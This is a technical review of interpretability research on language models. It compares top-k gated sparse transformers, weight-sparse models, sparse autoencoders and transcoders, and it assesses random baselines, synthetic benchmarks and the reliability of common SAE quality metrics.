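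Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use the gated MLP equation above to make neurons interpretable. Their models have five layers and a residual stream of width 256, and they train on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has N = 256M neurons, where M is a width multiplier. They trained one model for every combination of seven values of M, from 1 to 64, with K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no gate, which makes 35 models. (K is the k of the top-k gate.)

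The final loss roughly followed

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

According to this formula, lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3% ($8^{0.015} \approx 1.03$). Cancelling that increase would require an MLP about 2.3 times as wide ($8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$). The same reduction raised the loss by about 5% in the 8-layer model of Takahashi and colleagues, though with different data and the gate in a different place.

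The formula is only a rough guide to such small effects. For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, but the actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the size of the 3% effect. All 35 models also used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the loss varies between training runs.

An ungated model with M = 4 had about the same loss as the main model with M = 32, so the gated model needed about eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. Dead neurons limit how much adding neurons can offset the gate's effect on loss. Korznikov and colleagues reset rarely active neurons every 1,000 steps, but 22.9% of neurons were still dead at M = 64 and K = 8, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

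### Are its neurons interpretable?

To score interpretability automatically, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its strongest activations, then tested the description on 20 new passages. Half of the passages activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
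| No gate, M = 4 (same loss) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| No gate, M = 32 (same width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Gate with K = 8, M = 32 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The two controls make this better evidence than most comparisons of this kind. An ungated model with the same loss scores far lower, so worse text prediction alone doesn't explain why the gated neurons are easier to describe. Width accounts for only a small part of the gain. The ungated models also have a ReLU, so many of their neurons are probably inactive on any given token, as in T5, but this ordinary sparsity evidently isn't enough to make them as easy to describe. The gate keeps only 8 of 8,192 neurons, or about 0.1%.

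However, extreme sparsity may make the test itself easier. A neuron active on one token in a thousand is likely to respond to something narrow, such as the word "lesson" near the end of a story, so a passage without that word is easy to rule out.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits, small sets of neurons that are enough to produce a prediction. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, it kept 95% of that probability. Switching off only those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth. When the researchers set a neuron that seemed to represent hunger to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" all became less likely.

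They repeated this on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, with a median of 12. Some of these circuits are sufficient but not necessary. Three neurons could produce "mirror" at the end of "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but switching them off left about 90% of the probability, so other neurons must be able to produce the same word.

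The circuits are small partly because the gate directly limits how many neurons can be active. With eight active neurons per token in each of five layers, a circuit for a ten-token prompt can draw on at most 400 neuron activations, compared with about 410,000 in an ungated model of the same width. Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits from their ungated models, so it isn't clear how much smaller the gated models' circuits are.

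### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

The superposition hypothesis treats a dense layer as an approximation of a much wider sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of a sparse MLP with 8,192 neurons, taken from one layer of their main model. The dense MLP explained about 92% of the variance in those outputs.

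They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's activity. The second number mostly follows from the first. There are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, so if each sparse neuron is linked to 20 dense ones, each dense neuron is linked to about 160 sparse ones on average.

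One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, involving the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The mixing also appeared in the weights, where a dense neuron's weight vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of its sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 when the pairing was shuffled. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons.

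So compressing a sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons in a model of real but very simple text. But the dense layer learned to copy a sparse layer, whereas an ordinary language model learns from text, so the experiment can't show that neurons in ordinary models are polysemantic for the same reason.

### Can polysemanticity hide somewhere else?

Anthropic researchers had already run into a way for features to stay hidden in a model designed to be interpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP's activation function with

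$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In SoLU models, large scores suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). People who didn't know which model a neuron came from looked at the passages that activated it most. They quickly found a plausible explanation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with about 35% in ordinary models.

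On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. The penalty disappeared when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size. They later suspected that this step allows superposition to return. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, but if the whole vector is small, the normalisation enlarges it again. The feature then survives in small activations that researchers don't examine. They also cautioned later that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to whether it is monosemantic in general, especially when researchers have designed the model to make those examples look clean.

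A top-k gate closes this route because rescaling can't restore a value of exactly zero, which is Korznikov and colleagues' argument for using a hard gate. But other routes remain. A model could represent a feature by a combination of neurons instead of a single one, since there are about 2⁸⁹ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 8,192. The residual stream is also still dense. The five MLPs have 40,960 neurons in total, all writing into 256 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap.

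The strong-activation problem also applies to the Sparse Transformer's score, because the test picks active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. Weak activations can occur in quite different contexts. For example, one published neuron responds to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but at a tenth of its maximum strength it also activates on "that" and "it" in sentences where no reveal follows. A description based on strong activations would miss these weaker ones, though they may matter little for the model's output.

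### Removing weights instead of activations

A neuron that rarely activates can still connect to every entry of the residual stream. To make these connections readable too, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with mostly zero weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, which amounts to a top-k gate on weights. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but much less strictly, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

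Researchers tested weight-sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks in Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. At the same overall loss, circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model. The Sparse Transformer study lacks this comparison.

One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron detects an opening quote, a second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting this unexpected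 failure is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than finding plausible labels for its neurons.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes prediction worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and is easier to interpret, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

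They are therefore also trying to use a weight-sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the two models with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. Each bridge has a linear encoder, a gate that keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, and a linear decoder. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it reintroduces reconstruction error.

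### Built-in sparsity compared with an SAE

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) compares the two approaches directly, though without a top-k gate. Its model, CRATE, subtracts a constant from every score and sets negative results to zero, much as an L1 penalty does. For models with one to three layers, Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on the activations of matching GPT-2-style models.

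CRATE's neurons had higher automated interpretability scores than the SAE's latents when tested with long passages, but lower scores with the short passages that Anthropic uses. CRATE also predicted text less well than GPT-2. Sparsity may not be the whole reason, because CRATE's larger versions have only about two thirds as many parameters.

### Larger models

Two of these studies found that the benefit shrank in their largest models. In the 64-layer SoLU model, with about 50 billion parameters, evaluators found an explanation for 42% of neurons, compared with 33% in the ordinary model. Neurons in a model this large may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than a minute or two to recognise. With 6 layers, CRATE was clearly ahead of GPT-2 on all three interpretability scores, but with 12 layers it was nearly level on two of them.

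The top-k language models that researchers have examined for interpretability are smaller than that SoLU model. Takahashi and colleagues' largest has about 1 billion parameters. The Sparse Transformer was trained only on children's stories, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle abstract reasoning or world knowledge. Its neurons may be easy to label partly because the stories contain few abstract ideas.

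Korznikov and colleagues think larger versions are feasible because mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate MLPs and run only a few of them per token, already expand the MLP width by a factor of 8 to 64 with little extra computation. But those models skip whole blocks of neurons without computing their scores. A top-k gate has to score every neuron before selecting any, so the extra width would require more computation.

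## Can a decomposition score well and still miss the model's own features?

In early 2024, Anthropic researchers replaced the L1 penalty in their SAEs with a tanh penalty. L0 and the share of loss recovered both improved, but the latents became harder to interpret, so they abandoned the method.

The scores improved because the new penalty barely shrinks strong latents. In its simplest form, the penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \tanh(z_i)$. Near zero, tanh rises almost as fast as z, but then it levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about λ to the loss, however strong it is. In the earlier example with λ = 0.8, the L1 penalty lowers the coefficient of 3.0 by 0.4, while a tanh penalty lowers it by only 0.004. The smaller shrinkage reduces the reconstruction error, but nothing in the new penalty pushes the directions toward the model's features.

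Anthropic later softened its verdict, after comparing top-k and Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs. The tanh penalty had produced many dense latents, and top-k did too. At k = 50, 261 latents were active on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 in an L1 SAE with an L0 of 38. At k = 100, dozens were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. At lower k, however, the dense latents didn't seem to be a problem. The researchers also scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each one came from, and saw no clear difference between the three types. They concluded that the tanh latents may not have been as bad as they first thought, at least in wide SAEs with a low L0. (Their blind test left out the weakest activations, which would have revealed the type of SAE.)

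Whichever verdict is right, the better L0 and loss didn't show whether the latents had improved. Interpretability isn't conclusive either, because a latent can be easy to describe without being one of the model's features. A direct check requires a model whose features the researchers already know.

### A test with known units

The Sparse Transformer is such a model, because the gate inside each MLP lets at most eight neurons contribute to an output. The MLP in its layer 2 has 8,192 neurons and computes

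$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad |S(x)| \le 8$$

where S(x) is the set of active neurons for the input x, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron i, and $v_i$ is the vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained a top-k SAE on the outputs y to see whether its directions would match the vectors $v_i$. They also trained a transcoder, which produces y from x instead of from y itself. Both had 8,192 latents and k = 8, exactly like the MLP.

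For each true vector, they found the most similar direction $d_j$ in the trained network and then averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, d_j)$$

| | Normalised error | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE explains 96% of the variance, but a cosine similarity of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of 62 degrees between a true vector and its closest match. Some of that similarity would arise by chance. If 8,192 directions were drawn uniformly at random in 256 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24.

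This should be a favourable case for an SAE. With an ordinary language model, nobody knows the right width or k, and the activation vectors may not be sparse sums. Here the outputs are sparse sums with positive strengths, the width and k are correct, and the SAE could in principle learn the true vectors as its dictionary. The failure therefore can't be due to too few latents, or to feature mixing caused by a k below the true number of active features.

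The SAE still fails because its training loss measures how close the sum is to y, whichever vectors produce it. With 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions, many different sets of eight can add up to nearly the same output. The encoder must also identify the eight vectors from y alone, using a single matrix. Even when all eight strengths are equal, Makhzani and Frey's theorem guarantees the right choice only if no two vectors have an inner product above 1/16, or about 0.06. Among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest pair would have an inner product of about 0.34. So an SAE with the correct decoder could still pick the wrong latents, and training might then lower the error by moving the decoder away from the true vectors.

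The transcoder doesn't have this difficulty. The MLP selects its active neurons by multiplying x by one matrix and keeping the largest results. A transcoder can do the same, so it could copy the MLP exactly.

Korznikov and colleagues argue instead that the transcoder has the harder task, since the SAE receives its target as input, and that the transcoder does better because it has to reproduce a computation. As evidence, they note that it also scores higher when its gate differs from the MLP's. They tried k = 4, k = 16, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. In these tests, the SAE's similarity stayed between 0.365 and 0.469, and the transcoder's was at least 1.5 times as high. But all of these transcoders still received x, so the variants don't rule out the simpler explanation that the active neurons are easier to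 identify from x than from y. On either explanation, a transcoder is the better choice for finding the units of an MLP.

Even the transcoder's similarity of 0.709 is well short of 1, with an error of just 1%.

The cosine measure has blind spots of its own:

- An average of 0.465 could mean that the SAE partly recovered every vector, or that it recovered about 30% of them perfectly and the rest no better than chance.
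- One latent can be the closest match for several true vectors.
- Every neuron counts equally, including the 3.5% that are dead, which neither network could learn from the data.
- The measure compares only directions, so a latent can score perfectly and still activate on the wrong tokens.

The test also assumes that each feature has its own neuron, which may not be true of every feature.

### Transcoders and SAEs on ordinary models

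Transcoders also tend to do better on ordinary language models, as far as the usual scores can show. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both kinds of network with a top-k gate on the same MLPs. Their preferred design is a skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

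The detection score in this table is an automated interpretability score. The loss increase is the rise in cross-entropy when the network's output replaces the MLP's output.

| Model | k | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
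| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The descriptions of transcoder latents also stayed accurate further down the range of activation strengths.

The advantage in loss comes from the skip path. Without it, the transcoder for Pythia-160M scored 78.7% on detection at k = 32 but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE. At k = 64 it raised the loss by 1.46%, nearly twice the SAE's increase. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ is dense and acts on every token, so no latent describes its contribution. A skip transcoder with k = 32 is therefore less sparse than its L0 suggests.

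SAEs and skip transcoders had similar sparse probing results and about the same rate of feature absorption, although Paulo and colleagues call the absorption results noisy. None of these scores compares the latents with known features.

For a narrow task, researchers can build a reference by hand. Anthropic describes a study in which Makelov and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They used labelled examples to build a dictionary for three attributes, the two names and their order. This dictionary did well on all their tests. SAEs did worse, especially those trained on general text rather than only on sentences of this type. This comparison is less clean than the one with the Sparse Transformer because GPT-2 need not represent the task by those three attributes, but the labelled dictionary's success suggests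 that it does.

### SAEs with random parts

If a score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that can't learn them should get a low score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. They used three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
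- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's rows stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the activation thresholds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction may move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The tests covered two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. One of them, RAVEL, replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others alone.

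These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

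In a single run, the soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Frozen versions of an ordinary top-k SAE were similarly competitive at the same layer and L0.

The paper's claim that the frozen SAEs "match" fully trained ones is too strong. In its own significance tests across all three layers, the fully trained SAE was better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The results do support the narrower claim that the gaps are surprisingly small.

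Some of the small gaps also come from the scale of the editing score. An edit that changes nothing leaves every other attribute alone, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama, one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of 0.5, which is chance, but its editing score was 0.485, not far below the fully trained SAE's 0.527. At this layer, then, the test barely distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better than changing nothing, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 is well above that baseline.

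### What a random baseline refutes

A high score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found the model's features. A baseline SAE with random directions reaches 0.692 on probing, so a trained SAE's score of 0.721 is weak evidence that its directions are right. They may still be right, because a dictionary of true features and a partly random one can get similar scores on a test that is too easy. Korznikov and colleagues draw this distinction, and describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs.

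The baselines are also only partly random, because each restricts half of the SAE. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and both probing and automated interpretability depend only on that. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore do well on these two tests because its encoder has learned something real about the language model. The frozen decoder in the table also contained some information about the model, since its random directions had the same covariance as real activation vectors. When the directions were evenly spread instead, the SAE explained only 43% of the variance and its probing score fell to 0.669.

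The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction u that is perpendicular to a feature's direction f. It can move to

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

and still satisfy the restriction, while its cosine similarity with the feature becomes 0.6. That is higher than the 0.465 that an unrestricted SAE averaged on the Sparse Transformer. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting close enough to reach a given feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is right about exact matches, but it doesn't rule out partial ones, which are open to every latent.

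Their stricter versions answer this objection in part:

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest possible similarity to a perpendicular feature | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

At the strictest setting, at least 90% of each direction's squared length lies along its random initial direction, yet editing works almost as well as with the fully trained SAE. This is the paper's strongest evidence that editing can succeed without accurate directions.

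Ordinary SAEs may also stay near their starting point for some time. In one JumpReLU SAE, most directions had changed little after 5% of training, yet the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs trained from different random starts and finds that, with limited training compute, reconstruction can look finished while their dictionaries are barely more alike than random ones.

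### SAEs trained on random language models

SAEs can score well even on an untrained language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with randomly drawn weights. The latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and other SAE quality scores were broadly similar. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, covers a wide range of Pythia model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. It makes the more careful claim that the scores are similar "in many settings".

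A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, but it still turns different words into different vectors. An SAE can find latents for particular words in those vectors, and a language model can easily describe these latents.

One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the automated interpretation method used. The commenter, summarising what several interpretability researchers had written, was also unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. The second point matters more for anyone using SAEs to inspect a model. A better scoring method might separate trained from random transformers, but researchers would still need ablation to check that the model uses what a latent represents.

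### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers know the true feature directions in synthetic data, so they can check every learned direction against them. In *Sanity Checks*, Korznikov and colleagues also generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features present at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the total number of features and the number present at a time.

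When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK SAE. The ordinary top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a second test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

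High reconstruction scores mean little in this setting because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space very densely. As a rough estimate, a search that picked 20 of them one at a time could explain about 90% of the variance even if all 3,200 were random. An SAE's simple encoder can't search that way, but its error can still be fairly low when its dictionary is wrong.

Top-k's success is surprising because k was fixed while the number of features present varied between vectors. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions. The features were also independent, so the data lacked the correlations that lead SAEs to mix features.

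They dismiss this success as an artefact of the synthetic setup because frozen top-k SAEs were competitive in tests on real activations. But by the paper's own argument, those tests can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the features. The comparison therefore doesn't support their conclusion or show whether top-k's advantage carries over to language models.

*SynthSAEBench*, with its correlated and hierarchical features, is a more realistic test. It measures recovery by pairing each latent with a different true feature and averaging their cosine similarities, which prevents one latent from counting as the match for several features. Among the five SAE types that it compares, the ones that reconstruct best are not the ones that recover features best:

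- Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both feature recovery and F1. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next.
- Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery and F1 scores, despite poor reconstruction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the features the same. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, so most SAEs explained less variance as the number of dimensions fell, as expected. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their recovery and F1 scores fell. Their flexible search apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. This may help explain why SAEs with a simple encoder have been hard to beat, even though a better encoder would reconstruct more accurately.

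The two papers disagree about Matryoshka SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, top-k had the best recovery and Matryoshka the worst:

| SAE | Variance explained, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
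| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They used different training settings and didn't require one-to-one matches, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable. In this table, the top-k SAE is best at both reconstruction and recovery. Low error can accompany correct features but doesn't guarantee them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs themselves must be at fault, since they fall short even on data in which every feature is a single direction. But their SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so they could not have recovered every feature perfectly. They defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. Language models may also add difficulties that the benchmark leaves out. Anthropic describes work showing that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as positions on a circle, which no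 single direction can capture.

### Which quality measures hold up?

For ordinary language models, researchers have to rely on substitute measures, mostly from SAEBench. Chanin audited six of these by repeating each test with different random seeds, following the scores during training, and comparing them with known features in synthetic data where possible.

Two of the six, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that classifiers for related concepts keep working.

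SCR and TPP scores both fell during training when the test switched off 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell at the standard setting of 10 latents in two of the four SAEs. On synthetic data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR. The rank correlation between SCR and true feature recovery was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off but −0.64 with 500. TPP had almost no correlation with recovery at its standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

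Repeated tests of one public SAE, at the same layer of Gemma that Korznikov and colleagues used, show how large a difference between two single scores has to be before it means anything:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
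| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The most reliable measure was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The synthetic version of sparse probing also tracked feature recovery reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAE had the capacity to represent. It is better at identifying bad SAEs than at ranking good ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

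Small improvements are much harder to detect. Besides the reconstruction metrics, only sae-probes with one or five latents and RAVEL's combined score reliably distinguished Chanin's four similar SAEs. Different measures ranked very different SAEs in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but for similar SAEs the correlation was only 0.08. A small change tested on one training run can therefore score better on some measure largely by luck.

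The audit also affects how to read the frozen baselines. In the one-latent probing test, the fully trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.029, which is less than the smallest reliable difference between two single scores. Averaging over three training runs reduces the noise, but sae-probes would give a more precise comparison.

Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model. Both tests give fairly repeatable scores, but nobody has shown that these scores rise as an SAE recovers more of the model's features. The soft-frozen SAE also came closest to the fully trained one on these two tests.

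## Does the hard cutoff make latents unreliable?

Researchers want a labelled latent to activate whenever the feature it tracks is present. With a top-k gate, a latent can switch off even if its own score has hardly changed, because another latent's score has risen above it and pushed it out of the top k.

Suppose k = 3, and someone rewords a sentence about a pop group. The scores here are invented:

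| Latent | Score on the original | Score on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| Language | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Fame | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Travel | 1.30 | 1.36 |

"Travel" overtakes "fame" on the paraphrase, so "fame" switches off although its score fell by only 0.01. A plain ReLU would have kept all four latents both times. Reconstruction error barely changes. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, dropping "travel" adds 1.30² = 1.69 to the squared error on the original, and dropping "fame" adds 1.31² = 1.72 on the paraphrase.

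The margin at the selection cutoff is the gap between the last score that the gate keeps and the first that it rejects:

$$m(x) = a_{(k)}(x) - a_{(k+1)}(x)$$

Here $a_{(j)}$ is the j-th largest score, so the original sentence has a margin of 0.02. Each active latent also has its own margin, which is its score minus $a_{(k+1)}$. For "music" this is 1.80.

Feature sensitivity is the chance that an active latent stays active when the text changes but its meaning doesn't. If x′ is a paraphrase of x,

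$$S_i = \Pr\big[z_i(x') > 0 \,\big|\, z_i(x) > 0\big]$$

### Sensitivity at different values of k

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained top-k SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They used every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents) and three values of k, with three random starts for each. GPT-4o paraphrased the test texts, and the researchers checked that the meaning survived. These are the averages over the three widths:

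| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a margin below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from narrowest to widest. At width 12,288, the mean squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128. Choosing k by reconstruction error would therefore mean picking 128, the value with the least reliable rare latents.

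The label "rare" is misleading here because it covers latents active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, and with k = 128 and 12,288 latents, the average latent can be active on at most about 1%. The sensitivity scores exclude latents active on less than 0.5% of tokens, which make up about three quarters of the live latents in these SAEs. The results therefore apply to fairly ordinary latents, not to the really rare ones.

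The averages also don't show whether the decline occurs at every width. The paper's main result for width 12,288 and k = 128 is a sensitivity of 0.585. If the same value applies in the grid, k = 32 and k = 64 must average about 0.56 at that width, so sensitivity would not decline there. However, the same SAEs score 0.467 on a larger set of texts and 0.454 in another of the paper's comparisons, either of which would fit the decline. Evidently the choice of test can change the score nearly as much as k does.

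### Do rivals cause the dropouts?

An active latent can turn off because other latents score higher and it falls out of the top k, or because its own score falls to zero or below and the ReLU sets it to zero. Only the first is a problem with the cutoff.

To test the mechanism, Huang and colleagues sorted latents by their margin on the original text and divided them into eight equal groups. Three of the groups show the pattern:

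| Margin | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (nearest the cutoff) | 120.0 | 156.3 | 94.1% |
| Fourth smallest | 71.9 | 99.2 | 67.7% |
| Largest | 10.0 | 13.0 | 0.6% |

The 94.1% is probably too high. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include every latent in the top 128, even those with negative scores. The ReLU had already set those latents to zero on the original, so they couldn't switch off.

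The ranks also suggest that many of the latents that dropped out stayed in the top 128 but had negative scores. In the middle row, 67.7% of latents dropped out, yet the average rank on the paraphrase was 99. If all the dropouts had fallen below rank 128, the remaining latents would have had to climb from an average rank of about 72 to 37 or better, which is less likely.

Huang and colleagues note that the k-th largest score is often negative when k is large. On such inputs, the gate keeps every positive score, exactly as a ReLU would, so no latent is dropped because others scored higher.

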